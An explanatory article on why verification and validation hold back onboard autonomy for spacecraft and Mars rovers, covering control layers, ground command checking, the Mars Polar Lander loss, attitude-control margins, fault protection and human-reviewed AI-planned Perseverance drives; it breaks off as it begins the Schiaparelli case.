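# Verification and validation as the obstacle to more autonomous spacecraft and robots

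## Control layers on a spacecraft, and what verification and validation mean

An uncrewed spacecraft is a robot that people operate from a great distance. Its computers hold it steady, keep its antenna pointed at Earth and put it into a protective state when something breaks. Teams on the ground make most of the choices about what to do next, such as which crater to photograph, where to drive today or when to fire the main engine. They then write the commands, check them and radio them up. Software that could make some of these choices on board has existed since the 1990s, but mission managers have mostly declined to fly it. The usual explanation is that nobody can show convincingly, before launch, that such software will behave well in the situations it will face. Engineers call the work of showing this verification and validation, or V&V, and they disagree about how much of the managers'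 caution is due to its difficulty. Makers of ground robots and self-driving cars face the same problem, but they can test their machines every day.

### From the reaction wheel to the mission

Engineers describe the control of a spacecraft as a stack of layers. Each layer sends a target to the layer below and receives a measurement of the result. The number of layers varies by author. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a stack that runs from the actuators up to a human operator. A spacecraft that has to photograph a crater can serve as an example.

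The bottom layer consists of actuators: thrusters, motors, and reaction wheels, which are flywheels that turn the craft one way by accelerating in the opposite direction. Their electronics measure little more than wheel speed or valve position, and they continuously follow the last commanded value without making decisions.

One layer up, servo control software compares the craft's attitude (its orientation in space) with the intended attitude and calculates the wheel speeds or bursts of thrust needed to correct any difference, without human involvement. Teaching slides from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) put the usual rate at several times a second. Some low-level loops run faster. Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999, read the contact sensors in its legs 100 times a second, and its engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to keep it from tipping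 over, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) investigation report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*.

The trajectory or path layer plans how to get from one state to another. For the photograph, it plans a turn that points the camera at the crater without sweeping it across the Sun. The layer measures tracking error, which is how far the craft is from where it should be on the path, and issues a new position or attitude target every few seconds or minutes. Ground teams compute many such paths in advance; landers and rovers compute some of their own. The path layer also has to give the servo layer below it time to respond before issuing the next target. Hobbs and colleagues connected a flight processor to a simulator and ran a neural network that issued attitude targets. They found that the network had to issue them less often so that the satellite could settle between turns.

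Task execution works through the list: turn, warm up the camera, expose, store the picture. The measurements are coarse, such as whether a step has finished or a temperature is in range, and the steps last minutes or hours. An onboard computer normally runs the list, but people write it and normally decide what to do when a step fails. An executive is a program that runs the list and also decides on board how to respond when a step does not go as expected.

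Planning determines which tasks go on the list, given the battery, memory, hours of daylight and any tasks left over from the day before. Hobbs and colleagues describe the mission planner as traditionally human, though software can fill the role. Such software, also called a planner, usually searches for a schedule that satisfies a set of goals and constraints. For a Mars rover, planning happens about once a day, since NASA's Perseverance team sends its rover new commands daily. The top layer, above planning, is mission intent, meaning what the mission is for and which risks are worth taking. Scientists and managers set it, monitor whether the plans can still achieve it, and revise it over months or years.

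The most important boundary is just above servo control. A decision loop is any loop above this boundary in which the observed state determines the next activity, route or response. It is a ground loop when the spacecraft sends its observations to Earth as telemetry and people there make the choice and send it back as commands.

### Timed sequences and goals

A ground loop traditionally produces a command sequence, which is a list of timed commands. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, a mid-2000s survey by Freed, Bonasso and other NASA researchers, gives a two-line example. The first command turns on thruster A on day 13 at 12 hours, 5 minutes and 27.2 seconds, and the second turns it off at 29.5 seconds past the same minute. The thruster fires for 2.3 seconds, and the craft turns by whatever angle that produces. The goal-based equivalent states that while camera 1 is imaging target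 T, the craft's attitude should be f(T), the orientation that the target requires. It specifies no thruster or clock time.

Suppose the craft has drifted two degrees before the burn. The sequence still fires the thruster for 2.3 seconds, so the camera ends up two degrees off. A goal-based controller measures the actual attitude and computes a different burn, or no burn if an earlier manoeuvre has already turned the camera to its target. The sequence is open-loop, meaning that it does not respond to the craft's current state. Freed and colleagues explain that when conditions differ from the prediction, the craft has to abandon the sequence and go into safe mode, a minimal state with power and communication secured, until a new sequence arrives from Earth.

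The example slightly understates what existing spacecraft can do. A craft with closed-loop attitude control already accepts goals of this kind, since its servo takes a commanded attitude and determines the thruster timings itself. Goals at the planning layer, such as "photograph these five craters by Thursday", are still rare. They leave the order, the timing and the power budget to software. Sequences also work well when conditions are predictable, as Freed and colleagues grant they are during the long cruise between planets, when celestial mechanics accounts for most of what changes. They think goals become necessary only in less predictable surroundings. A large advantage of sequences is that a person can read one beforehand and know what the craft will try to do. Ground teams rely on this for the checks they make before they send anything.

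### Waiting for Earth

The speed of light limits how fast a ground loop can respond, and most ground loops are a good deal slower than that limit. NASA puts the distance between Earth and Mars at 54.6 million to 400.2 million kilometres, which a radio signal covers in about 3 to 22 minutes. JPL's *The Mars Relay Network Connects Us to NASA’s Martian Explorers* gives the one-way delay as 11 minutes 22 seconds when the Perseverance rover landed in February 2021. If a sensor at that distance detected a fault and an engineer on Earth answered instantly, the reply would arrive 1,364 seconds after the detection. That is about 27,000 times the 50 milliseconds in which Mars Polar Lander had to stop its engines. An attitude loop running five times a second would complete 6,820 cycles during the wait.

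For slower decisions, the light delay matters less than the schedule of communication passes. Rovers on Mars send almost all their data home through orbiters that pass overhead. For Perseverance, the share is 99.9 per cent of science data, according to JPL's press kit. The landing-day plan had one orbiter relaying the landing shortly before 1 p.m. California time, a second passing over at about 4:27 and a third at about 6:36. The three and a half hours before the second pass are about nine times the round-trip light time. People also need hours to read the data, agree on a response and check it, so they complete about one cycle of receiving data and sending commands each day, although the light delay alone would allow many.

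In a technical update on the guidance and control of future missions, NASA (2021) expects some missions to need decisions more often than delay, bandwidth and contact windows allow from the ground. These limits are a reason to move decisions on board.

### Two kinds of being right

Verification is showing that a system meets its specification, with evidence for every "shall" in the requirements document. Validation is showing that the system does what its users and mission need, which includes showing that the specification was the right one. *Product Validation*, part of NASA's systems engineering handbook, says that verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation proves whether "the right product was done".

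A system can pass verification and fail validation, as the software on Mars Polar Lander probably did. The lander's legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground, and the jolt could make a leg's sensor signal contact for 5 to 33 milliseconds. A system requirement guarded against false signals by forbidding any use of the sensor data until the lander was close to the surface (12 metres in the first version, 40 later). The specification the programmers worked from omitted this requirement. It required the software to read each sensor 100 times a second, reject any sensor that already showed contact when the landing check began, and declare a landing after two consecutive contact readings from a good sensor. At that rate, a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two consecutive contact readings.

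The code did all of that, but it also stored the false contact from the unfolding legs and never cleared it. At 40 metres the sensors would read normally again and pass the health check, but the code would still count the stored contact and shut off the engines at once. The lander would then fall and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Engineers on the 2001 lander project fixed the fault by adding one line that resets the stored value.

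The lander sent no telemetry during its descent, so the JPL board could only call this cause likely. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which reviewed the same loss, called it the most probable. The tests followed the software specification, so they did not check for the requirement it left out. The error was a failure of validation if one starts from the software specification, which the code met but which was itself wrong, and a failure of verification if one starts from the system requirements, which the code did not meet, because nobody had run the check that would have shown the mismatch.

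NASA estimated in 2021 that planning and carrying out V&V takes about 80 per cent of the time on a typical spacecraft project, and design takes the other 20. Validation is harder than verification for space missions because, under the handbook, it involves confirming that a product works in its intended environment, and engineers can't test a Mars lander on Mars before launch.

### Automation, autonomy and autonomy software

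NASA defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals without external control, whereas automation still needs direction, such as a preplanned set of instructions. For example, a spacecraft running a timed sequence is automated, while one that is told to photograph five craters and works out how to do so is autonomous. Neither requires artificial intelligence, although NASA expects autonomous systems to use some.

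The definition of autonomy is hard to apply to intermediate cases such as attitude control, which achieves a goal, the commanded attitude, without outside help between commands. Read literally, the definition would count both attitude control and a thermostat as autonomous. A working definition can instead describe autonomy software as software that takes over a part of the control process that a human normally performs.

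This working definition excludes attitude control on an uncrewed craft. The control loop runs several times a second and signals take minutes to arrive, so no human could do the job, and the software is not taking it over from one. The definition also excludes fault protection, the onboard software that detects failures and responds to them. People sometimes have time to respond to a failure but no way to reach the craft. Mars Polar Lander had a timer meant to switch to a backup receiver if no command had arrived for a set period, at one point 24 hours. People could decide to switch within that time, but they could not send the command through a failed receiver.

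Landing is a harder case. Perseverance used terrain-relative navigation, which matches camera images of the ground against a map to work out the craft's position, and its software then selected a safe place to land. That is a decision in the everyday sense, but the software does not meet the working definition, because with a signal delay of more than 11 minutes no one on Earth could have made the choice. The definition depends on the setting as well as the job, so the same program would meet it in a crewed lander, where a person could choose the landing spot, as Apollo commanders did by looking out of the window.

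The neural network that Hobbs and colleagues flew on a small satellite in low Earth orbit is a different kind of borderline case, because its task was close to attitude control, which the working definition excludes. It chose where to point a sensor. It used the direction that the mission specified when it could, and a direction off to one side when the Sun was about to come within 45 degrees of the sensor's line of sight. It counts as autonomy software because it set the targets for the servo to follow, which a human planner on the ground would otherwise have done. A network that commands the reaction wheels directly, like one that the University of Würzburg demonstrated, is still attitude control, however much machine learning it uses.

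The word "normally" ties the definition to current practice. Once every mission hands a job to software, humans no longer normally do it, and software that does it no longer counts as autonomy software. Autonomy software therefore always does jobs that people have not yet entirely handed over, so the observation that missions distrust it is partly true by definition. The definition does not determine which jobs missions have handed over so far.

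The communication delay is a reason to move decisions on board, and software that can make some of them exists, but the control loops above servo level still mostly run through the ground. Freed and colleagues could name two prominent exceptions, both partial. NASA's Remote Agent was meant to run the Deep Space 1 probe for its whole mission, but got only partial control for two weeks when little was at stake. A second experiment went aboard the Earth Observing-1 satellite only after the satellite had completed its planned mission. Two decades later, Hobbs and colleagues still describe a "trust gap", in which engineers have tested these systems too little to trust them and so don't give them the flights that would test them. Pecheur had already blamed testing in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (2000), arguing that once software closes its own loops on board, the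 range of possible situations grows too large to test scenario by scenario. Gat, in *Autonomy software verification and validation might not be as hard* (2004), thought the problem overrated and argued that many of the methods engineers use on traditional spacecraft software would also work for autonomy software.

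## How people on the ground verify a spacecraft's commands

Ground teams verify commands by predicting what a particular plan will do to the spacecraft in its state that day, and they start again for the next plan. Mars rovers show the process well because their surroundings change with every drive. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) is a detailed public account of operations for Curiosity, the NASA rover that landed in 2012. It is based on interviews with thirteen members of the rover's operations team and a sol-by-sol review of three of its science campaigns (a sol is a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than Earth's).

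### From telemetry to uplink

The cycle begins when data arrives from the rover. Engineers assess the vehicle's state and check which of the previous day's activities worked. They rely on the "decisional" pass, the last orbiter relay whose data reaches Earth before the planning shift starts. Their assessment catches faults that have left a trace in the data, but misses anything that changes after the pass or that the sensors can't measure. Two and a half years into Perseverance's mission, its wheels jammed against rocks while steering on two successive sols. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) compares these rocks to icebergs, because only a small part showed above the surface and the ground held the rest firmly in place. Earlier images could hardly have revealed the danger.

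Next the team chooses activities. A second group, which looks about a week ahead, has already prepared a skeleton plan with the sol's main objectives, communication windows, and limits on energy, time and data volume. Scientists pick their targets from the new images, and engineers plan a drive. People who know what else the mission is doing can catch conflicts at this stage. During a campaign at Pahrump Hills, planners noticed that their objectives interfered with high-priority observations of a comet passing close to Mars, and they postponed the campaign for three sols. Planners are worse at estimating how long activities will take, which depends on light, terrain and temperature.

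The team then turns the activities into command sequences. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the plan for Curiosity's sol 780. A master sequence runs a block of science observations, a drive with stops for pictures, and a block of pictures from the new location. Each block includes spare time in case an activity runs long, followed by a cleanup that ends whatever is still running. This makes the plan easier to check, because one block running late can't delay the next.

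Engineers compare the predicted effects of a command sequence with flight rules, which are written limits that no sequence may break, such as a minimum angle between a camera and the Sun. *Heading Versus Tilt Chart for Assessing HGA Occlusion and Flop Risk* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2016) describes a similar aid for Curiosity's planners, a chart for judging, from the rover's heading and tilt, the risk that something will block its high-gain antenna, the dish it points at Earth. A planner can look up the heading at which a drive would end and choose a different one if the risk is too high. Such checks are reliable only when a rule covers the hazard and the prediction is right. The chart, for example, gives the wrong answer if the rover stops at a steeper tilt than expected.

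Simulation tests the plan as a whole. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how deep-space teams in the 1990s often ran a sequence of dozens or hundreds of commands on a testbed that predicted the spacecraft's response, then revised the sequence if they didn't like the result. A simulation can reveal that two activities which each obey the rules would together drain the battery, but not effects that its models leave out. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out, for example, that the shape of the terrain does not fully determine how much a rover's wheels will slip. On one of three campaigns, Curiosity slipped so much that the team gave up on its original destination. Temperature predictions can also be wrong. Perseverance's planners used to decide in advance when a heated mechanism would be warm enough to use. Eight times between sols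 142 and 777, the mechanism was still too cold at that time and the activity failed.

The team reviews draft commands in a series of meetings through the planning shift, then delivers the approved version for uplink. Reviewers can object to things that no rule or model covers, such as an observation that is safe but scientifically useless. However, they work from the same incomplete data as everyone else. On Curiosity, some approved observations missed their targets and others were badly lit. After the spacecraft carries out the plan, engineers compare the telemetry with their predictions and investigate any large differences. This is too late to change that plan, but it shows them where their models are wrong.

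Curiosity made 27 drives in the three campaigns, and Gaines and colleagues classed 14 of them as nominal. Planners shortened another nine because they couldn't see enough of the ground ahead. Three stopped early with a fault, one because the rover's hazard detection found a large rock in the way and two because the ground had too few features for the rover to track its position. One more left the rover too unsteady for the science planned there. The usual remedy was to plan another drive. On this small record, the checks are better at keeping the rover safe than at making its plans succeed. A rover can tolerate failed plans because it can normally stop and wait without harm.

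### One plan against all plans

When software plans on board, people on the ground lose the chance to make these checks. Some argue that this makes the software much harder to verify.

1. Before the ground team writes a plan, it has telemetry describing the rover's situation.
2. The team finishes the plan before sending it, and the rover either carries out that plan or stops.
3. The team therefore only has to show that this plan is safe in this situation.
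4. A planner on board writes its plan after the last human check, for a situation that nobody on Earth has seen.
5. It could meet too many situations, and write too many plans, for people to inspect them one by one.
6. Whoever approves the planner therefore has to show in advance that every plan it might write will be safe in the situation for which it writes it.

The ground team has to show that one plan is safe in one situation. The people approving the planner have to show that, for every situation the mission might meet, the planner will produce a plan that is safe in that situation.

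The number of possible plans grows quickly even in small problems. A spacecraft told to photograph five craters can visit them in 120 different orders. If its planner may also skip craters when power runs short, there are 326 possible plans, including the one that photographs nothing. Varying the start times would add more. A ground team would write and check only one of these plans.

The ground team knows less than the argument implies. The telemetry is hours old by the time the rover acts on the new plan, and part of the route may be hidden behind a ridge. The team therefore checks one plan against a range of situations close to the one it predicts, and adds spare time to every block to allow for them. The two tasks differ in degree, but the difference is very large, because one day's uncertainty about one plan is much less to examine than several years of situations, each with its own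 plan.

The people approving a planner may not have to check every plan it could write during a mission, since they can still check its goals before each use. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes how a ground team might do this for an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Before each flyby, scientists would rank their goals and the team would simulate the plans that might result on board. The team would group similar results, look closely at those that came near a limit, and adjust the goals until it was satisfied. It would then be examining only the plans the software might write for that flyby, though the check would cover only the cases the team thought to simulate. Castano and colleagues tried out mock-ups of the tools on JPL operators, which provided useful evidence about whether people can work this way but didn't measure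 how many bad plans they would miss.

### Ground teams also make mistakes

A sceptic can reply that nobody has verified the ground process to this standard either. Its simulators are software and have their own bugs. JPL trains and certifies its human planners without proof that every plan they write will be safe. It would be odd to require planning software to be right in every possible situation before it flies when the people it would replace don't have to be.

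Ground teams make mistakes, and their tools have faults. In 1995 the developers of Remote Agent, the planning software that later flew on Deep Space 1, tested a prototype on a simulated arrival at Saturn. According to Pell and colleagues, the prototype had to handle unintended errors in the simulator as well as the planned failures. A mistake can also survive years of daily checks. Perseverance's motor software waited 110 milliseconds for a brake to close before it released control of the motor. Telemetry from sol 1108, three years into the mission, showed a steering motor turning about 100 degrees after the wait ended, and engineers then found the same problem in six earlier drives. Tests with a twin rover on Earth confirmed that the brakes could take longer to close than the limit set for Curiosity. Perseverance's brakes work in pairs, and one brake could delay the other. The team raised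 the wait to 250 milliseconds.

Missions have always flown without exhaustive proof, so it is unreasonable to demand it of an onboard planner. That is a weaker reason to think a planner needs no more evidence than a ground team does. Several people and several tools check a plan written on Earth. They don't all make the same mistakes, and any of the people can stop the plan for a reason nobody had thought to write down. Moving the planning on board removes these reviewers as well as the people who write the plan. Software checks can replace some of the reviewers' work, but then somebody has to verify the checks.

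A fairer test would compare how often human-reviewed plans fail with how often a planner's plans fail in the same conditions. The 27 Curiosity drives can't provide this comparison because there are too few of them and no planner attempted the same routes.

### What the ground loop costs

The most obvious drawback is waiting. Curiosity's team mostly works in the daytime on Earth, while Martian days drift against Earth's, so the rover's end-of-day data sometimes arrives too late in the working day for the team to use. The rover then wakes up the next morning without new commands. The team won't usually let it drive then, because it would end up somewhere they had no pictures of. Gaines and colleagues call these days "restricted sols", and they made up 41 per cent of the mission. A team willing to work at night could avoid much of this waiting.

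The rover also had spare time and energy that the team couldn't use. In the three campaigns, which lasted 19, 24 and 24 sols, it could have done an estimated 72, 62 and 70 more hours of campaign work, or about three more hours a sol. In each campaign, the rover worked towards the campaign's goals without being constrained by a multi-sol plan on only 32 to 42 per cent of sols. On another 12 of the 67 sols, it made little progress because it had just driven and the team had not yet seen where it was.

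Caution about timing wastes more, because planners typically overestimate how long activities will take and then add a margin, as slides from JPL explain, so the rover sits idle whenever things go to plan. In October 2023, an onboard planner on Perseverance began adjusting the times that controllers on the ground used to set. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that idle time has fallen significantly since then. That drop suggests that the waste was considerable, as does the gain in science productivity, which Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts at more than 10 per cent.

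A rover covers less ground when people have to see the whole route before it drives. For two months in 2024, Perseverance was in terrain too complex for it to navigate on its own, and human planners sent it only as far as they could see was safe. It averaged 43 metres a sol over 35 drives, against 130 metres over the 143 drives on which it navigated for itself. The terrain was also harder then, so the reliance on human planners explains only part of the difference.

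Verifying commands also depends on having enough trained people. Training someone for Perseverance's robotic operations team takes two to twelve months at half time, with rover planners taking the longest. On 7 February 2024 JPL laid off 570 employees and contractors, including nine from this team. A tenth left within a week, bringing the loss to 17.2 per cent of the team. The mission cancelled planning on the day of the layoffs. Verma and colleagues report that the team found enough people to cover its shifts for the rest of the month but had to suspend other work. One suspended project would have made the rover less dependent on the ground by letting it do close-up science after a self-navigated drive without waiting for people to confirm that the terrain was safe.

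Verification explains only part of these losses. Gaines and colleagues think the largest factor in Curiosity's lost productivity was its dependence on decisions from the ground, many of which were about which rock to study next. A planner proved safe would not have saved that time unless the scientists also trusted its choice of rocks. In the interviews, several people named the effort of producing command products, which includes validating them, as a main reason the rover had resources left over. The figures don't separate out the hours lost to checking, which could be anything from a small part of the total to most of it.

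### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes drawn by Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic. Nobody has shown that a large language model will always produce a safe route, or has much idea how to show it, so the drives suggest that missions can use planning software without verifying it first.

A route is a series of waypoints, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human planners usually put them no more than 100 metres apart. For these two drives, JPL's engineers gave Claude information from years of driving the rover, orbital images and data on the slope of the terrain. The model identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, built a path out of ten-metre segments, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

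The engineers then reviewed the AI's plan much as they would have reviewed a colleague's. They ran the commands through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending them, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, steering itself around obstacles between the waypoints. NASA's annotated image of the second route shows seven waypoints and an actual track very close to the planned one.

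The engineers checked half a million variables when they simulated these drives. This tested the two plans thoroughly, but it gave them almost no evidence about the route that the same AI model would plan across a different hillside.

The rover's drivers also made changes. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* calls these minor and describes one of them. Part of the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not been given, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out. We can't know whether Perseverance would have had trouble in the corridor without the change, but the review is meant to find such places,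 and in this case people found one using the extra pictures.

JPL automated the writing of the plan and kept verification on the ground. Engineers checked each route before it went to the rover, so they only had to satisfy themselves that two routes were safe, without having to show that Claude would always draw a safe one. A mission can use a generator that nobody knows how to verify, provided that people check everything it produces. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that this approach will halve the time they spend on route planning. It doesn't reduce the delay, because the rover still has to wait for Earth. It also relies on reviewers staying alert. They checked the first two routes closely, but they may be less careful with the hundredth after 99 good ones.

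The two detailed accounts come from JPL, which ran the trial, and Anthropic, which supplied the model and has a commercial interest in its success. Trade coverage by R&D World credits only NASA/JPL and Anthropic. The two detailed accounts don't quite agree. JPL writes that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners and produced the route without their input, whereas Anthropic writes that the model lacked the ground-level pictures and that the drivers altered the route. Perhaps JPL is describing only the first draft. Neither account compares Claude's routes with routes that human planners drew independently for the same ground, so it is unclear whether Claude's were better or worse.

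It is also unclear whether JPL has repeated the exercise, as no public report of a later AI-planned drive has turned up. In August 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) still referred to the 2025 test, and *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described AI route preparation as something NASA was testing.

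## Loops already closed on board: attitude control, fault protection and landing

Engineers already approve some flight software once, before launch, and then let it act in situations nobody on Earth has seen. Nobody reviews the individual commands an attitude controller sends to the reaction wheels, fault protection issues after a failure, or a lander sends to its engines. The evidence behind the approval varies widely among these three systems and is strongest for attitude control.

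### Attitude control on one axis

Consider a spacecraft that can turn about only one axis. Let θ be the angle between where it points and where it should point, θ' the rate at which that angle changes, and θ'' the angular acceleration. Let I be the craft's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to turn. A simple controller applies a torque that depends on the angle and the rate:

I·θ'' = −kp·θ − kd·θ'

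The kp term works like a spring that pulls the craft back towards its target, and the kd term works like a brake. Engineers choose both numbers, which they call gains. With too little braking, the craft swings back and forth past the target, and with too much it creeps towards it. The damping ratio expresses the balance:

damping ratio = kd / (2·√(kp·I))

A damping ratio of about 0.7 is a common compromise because the craft turns quickly and overshoots only slightly. But engineers don't know the inertia exactly, and it changes as the craft burns fuel. If they expect 100 kg·m² and choose kp = 4 N·m/rad and kd = 28 N·m·s/rad, the ratio is 0.70. The table shows what happens if the true inertia is 20 per cent lower or higher and the craft starts at rest, 10 degrees off target.

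| Inertia (kg·m²) | Damping ratio | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.78 | 0.2° |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.5° |
| 120 | 0.64 | 0.7° |

The ratio is proportional to 1/√I, so it falls smoothly as the inertia rises. An engineer who has checked 80 and 120 has therefore covered every value in between. This does not work for planners, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different plan.

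One can also prove that this idealised craft settles on target from any starting angle. The quantity ½·kp·θ² + ½·I·θ'² is the energy stored in the "spring" and in the rotation. Its rate of change is −kd·θ'², which is never positive, so the energy falls until the craft is at rest and pointing the right way. The proof holds for any inertia, but the equation leaves out delays in the electronics, solar panels that flex, and the limit on a wheel's torque.

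Engineers allow for some of these omissions with stability margins. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate before it stops settling, expressed as an angle within one cycle of oscillation. In the example, the margin is 65 degrees and a cycle takes about 20 seconds, so the loop can tolerate about 3.7 seconds of extra delay, far less than a radio signal takes to reach Mars and come back.

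The gain margin is the factor by which engineers could multiply both gains before the loop became unstable. If the electronics add half a second of delay, it is about 11. Multiplying both gains by 11 has the same effect on stability as dividing the inertia by 11, so a 20 per cent error in the inertia uses up very little of the margin. Most traditional requirements for stability and robustness rest on gain and phase margins, according to the GNC V&V Working Group's *Looking to the Future* (2024), a paper by engineers from NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and French and German research bodies. GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control, which means computing a path, working out where the craft is, and following the path.

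Checking a control system is expensive even when the theory behind it is good. *Verification, Validation, and Certification of Aerospace Control Systems* (Philippe, 2011) reproduces a typical cost breakdown from Lockheed Martin for safety-critical flight control, in which testing takes 34 per cent of the development cost and the control law itself 9 per cent. Margins also give little protection against a broken sensor or thruster. In August 2026 NASA abandoned a plan to raise the orbit of Swift, a $500 million space telescope, according to Aerospace America's *NASA calls off Swift observatory boost attempt, citing ‘control issue’* (2026). The plan depended on LINK, a servicing spacecraft that had already had attitude-control problems, according to Aviation Week's *Katalyst LINK Suffers Attitude-Control Issue*. Such problems can start in the software or the hardware, and it takes an investigation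 to find out which.

### Rules that end in safe mode

Fault protection traditionally relies on rules rather than an equation like the one for attitude. *APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (Cancro, 2010) describes how these rules worked on seven spacecraft programmes at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). The software scans the rules at regular intervals. Each rule compares a measurement with a limit, and if the condition holds for a set number of scans, the software issues a command or runs a block of commands. Requiring several scans keeps a single bad reading from triggering the response. For example, if the inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation and acceleration, draws more than 14 watts, a rule might command a switch to a spare.

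An engineer can test a rule like this in an afternoon, but testing how rules interact is harder. APL's ACE spacecraft, launched in 1997, had 64 rules, and its CONTOUR comet probe had 259 five years later. By then, designers had allowed rules to switch other rules on and off, and urgent responses to interrupt less urgent ones. The Mercury probe MESSENGER had only 208 rules, but they averaged 10.2 terms each against CONTOUR's 2.4, and Cancro estimates that the set was about three and a half times as complex. For STEREO, a later solar mission, acceptance testing of the rules took about 14 staff hours per requirement, and testing all 66 requirements took a year.

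Safe mode keeps verification manageable. Faults can occur in a huge number of situations, but the responses lead to the same protected state. Testers have to show that the spacecraft detects the fault, reaches safe mode and can survive there until the ground responds. The software acts alone for a short while, then people use telemetry to work out what broke and decide what to do next, so testers don't have to show that the spacecraft can do either. Engineers can also set the fault limits cautiously, because a false alarm during a quiet cruise loses some observing time and rarely does anything worse.

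None of this helps during orbit insertion. A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine near its closest approach to slow down enough to stay, and if it stops to wait for instructions, it flies past. It may also be out of contact. When NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter arrived in September 1999, it passed behind Mars five minutes into the manoeuvre and was never heard from again, according to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). It had approached too low and entered the atmosphere. Fault protection could not have corrected that, but the loss shows how little controllers on the ground can do during orbit insertion.

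For a manoeuvre like this, the fault response has to get the engine burning again, perhaps after restarting a computer or switching to a spare part. Testers have to check whether the craft can recover at each stage of the burn, with different amounts of fuel and time left, and whether a false alarm might end the mission. Cancro expected such recovery to spread beyond critical manoeuvres, so that spacecraft would rebuild a working system from a faulty one and carry on.

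NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) describes how engineers on HelioSwarm, a planned mission in which several spacecraft will fly together, generate failure analyses and fault trees from a computer model of the early design. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and traces it back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Generating the trees early should expose missing protection while the design is still cheap to change. It can't expose failures that the model can't represent, and the team still has to test that the spacecraft's responses to faults work.

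NASA has also given the company PiLogic a six-month award to develop onboard diagnosis for power, temperature and attitude control. The software is meant to identify the likely causes of a failure and estimate the probability of each, including for failures that spread between subsystems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Selects PiLogic to Advance Spacecraft Fault Detection with Exact AI* (2026), which is based on information from the company. If people read the diagnosis, a wrong one wastes their time. Letting the spacecraft act on it is much harder to validate than a retreat into safe mode, because someone has to decide beforehand how probable a cause must be before the craft switches off a component, and then show that the probabilities are accurate.

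### Simulated landings

A lander has no safe mode while it descends, and engineers can't rehearse the whole descent on Earth because the gravity is different and the air is far too thick. Dennehy (2023), in *Best Practices for the Design, Development, and Operation of Robust and Reliable...*, advises NASA engineers to test as they will fly, but concedes that Earth's gravity severely limits this for guidance and control. This work therefore relies very heavily on models.

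Engineers usually test landing systems with Monte Carlo simulation. They model the lander, its parachute, sensors and engines, and the atmosphere. For each run, a computer draws random values for uncertain quantities, such as wind speed, air density and sensor error, from ranges the engineers think realistic. It then computes the descent from entry to touchdown. After many runs, the engineers count the crashes and use the extremes of speed, rotation and fuel use to decide how much margin the design needs.

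The method is good at finding troublesome combinations of small errors that nobody would have thought to try, but it cannot detect an error that every run shares. If the parachute model omits some violent motion, 10,000 simulated landings will omit it too, and even if they all succeed, that will be very weak evidence that the real landing will.

### How Mars Polar Lander passed its tests

Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its software stored a false touchdown signal from the unfolding legs and later used it to shut off the engines. Engineers could have found this fault without Monte Carlo simulation. They knew about the false signals and ran a test in which the legs unfolded, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, so the problem didn't show up. They corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the full test. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent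 Assessment Team*, given to Congress, describes the wiring error. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that no test plan required a check that the software was immune to brief false signals.

JPL had another chance to catch the fault before the landing. After losing Mars Climate Orbiter, it brought together more than 50 senior engineers to look for ways the lander might fail. Their fault tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, which probably caused the loss of the lander. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software. The engineers accepted this account, but it was wrong about how the software behaved. Their final report is dated 1 December 1999, two days before the lander reached Mars.

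A tight budget contributed heavily to the loss. NASA wanted the landing for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier low-cost lander. The project replaced tests with analysis where it could, and JPL found that the project had not thoroughly validated some of the models it relied on, including the model of how the landing radar would respond to the terrain. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and in many key areas one person worked with no colleague to check the results. A better-funded team using the same methods might well have repeated the leg test. Because the loss more likely reflects too little spending on verification, it is weak evidence that landing software is too hard to verify.

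JPL's board said that omitting telemetry during the descent was defensible for the project but indefensible for the wider Mars programme, because later missions needed to know what had gone wrong.

### How Schiaparelli passed its tests

ESA sent the Schiaparelli test lander to Mars in 2016 to demonstrate a landing before a larger mission. It transmitted data during its descent, so investigators could reconstruct its failure almost second by second. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the official account of the inquiry, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired as ESA's inspector general.

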